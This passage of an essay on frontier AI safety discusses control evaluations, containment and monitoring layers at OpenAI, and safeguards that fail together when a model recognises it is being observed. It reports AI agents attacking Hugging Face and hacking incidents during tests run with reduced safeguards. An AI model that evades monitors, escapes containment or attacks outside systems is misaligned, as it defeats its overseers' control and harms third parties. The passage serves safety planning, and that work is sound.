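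Margins also depend on fairly smooth progress, and masked limits are one reason progress may be uneven. Better memory handling alone almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3's public games. If one weak tool is holding back a dangerous ability in the same way, a better tool could use up the whole margin in an afternoon. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to confidently bound the risk of losing control of AI, even over months. Companies can choose a larger margin, but they have no settled method for calculating how large it should be.

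### Testing each safeguard as if the others had failed

The remaining approach doesn't depend on knowing exactly how capable the model is. Developers assume that it could cause the harm if nothing stopped it, and ask whether each safeguard would hold on its own. Shlegeris compares this to a bank that plans as if some of its tellers were thieves. In a control evaluation, skilled people or AI systems take the role of the untrustworthy model and try to get past the monitoring. This tests safeguards against serious opposition before a dangerous model exists.

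OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes several layers of protection at each stage of a model's life. During research, the company contains models in closed environments, and its strongest models continually test the containment. Before and during internal use, it tests models' alignment and monitors their behaviour closely. For outside users, it adds protections against misuse. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that models train without an internet connection, that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds.

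A safety layer can go untested while the layer in front of it works. If the containment stops everything, the monitoring behind it never has to deal with an escaped agent, so its clean record, like the packers', doesn't show that it could. The 35-second limit helps only against harm that takes longer than 35 seconds, so even the off switch relies partly on an inability argument. OpenAI's continual testing of its containment is the right kind of evidence for that layer, but attacks by today's models can't show how it would hold up against much better ones.

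Suppose each of three safeguards fails in 10% of tests. If they fail independently, all three fail together in one case in a thousand. But a model that has learned to recognise when it is being observed might defeat all of them for the same reason, and then the figure could be close to one in ten. Testing each safeguard separately can't distinguish these cases, so developers also need some tests that use the same attack against two or more safeguards.

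This approach costs more than the others, and it is dangerous because testers may have to weaken one protection to see whether another holds. The events of July showed this danger. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test with reduced safeguards, and Claude's incidents also happened in tests that ran without its usual protections against hacking. A company that turns off one layer for a test needs the layer around the test to be stronger than normal, and it needs to test that outer layer first.

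### The cost of preparing for limits that never appear

There are reasonable objections to this early work. Most imaginable failures will never happen, and preparing for them leaves engineers less time to fix known faults. A safeguard designed for an imagined model may not fit the real one. Safeguards also inconvenience honest users, and Amodei counts Anthropic's biological protections among the measures that were "very costly to us commercially".

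Whether the objection holds depends roughly on how likely a failure is and how much it would cost. If preparing for one kind of failure costs $2 million, and having to stop work because of it would cost $50 million, preparation is worth the money when the chance of failure is above 4%. A company that prepared for ten imagined failures, each with a 2% chance of happening, would spend $20 million to avoid an expected loss of $10 million. If a failure could kill people or can't be undone, $50 million is far too low a figure, and preparation is justified at a lower chance of failure.

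Late preparation also has drawbacks. Cotra notes that after the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down their training to improve safety. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any training run of this kind with a leading model. The requirement would apply to every such run, whatever the model's scores, so it wouldn't depend on someone noticing that the model had passed a threshold. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases.

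The objection is strongest against building new protections for dangers that nobody has observed. It is much weaker against testing existing protections, because checking whether a monitor works when a skilled person tries to get past it requires no speculation. It would therefore be sensible to run those tests first, and to start early on a new safeguard only if it takes a long time to build or if the harm would be irreversible. For slower and more easily repaired harms, waiting for the threshold can be better, provided that a company can still tell from the tests when a model has crossed it.
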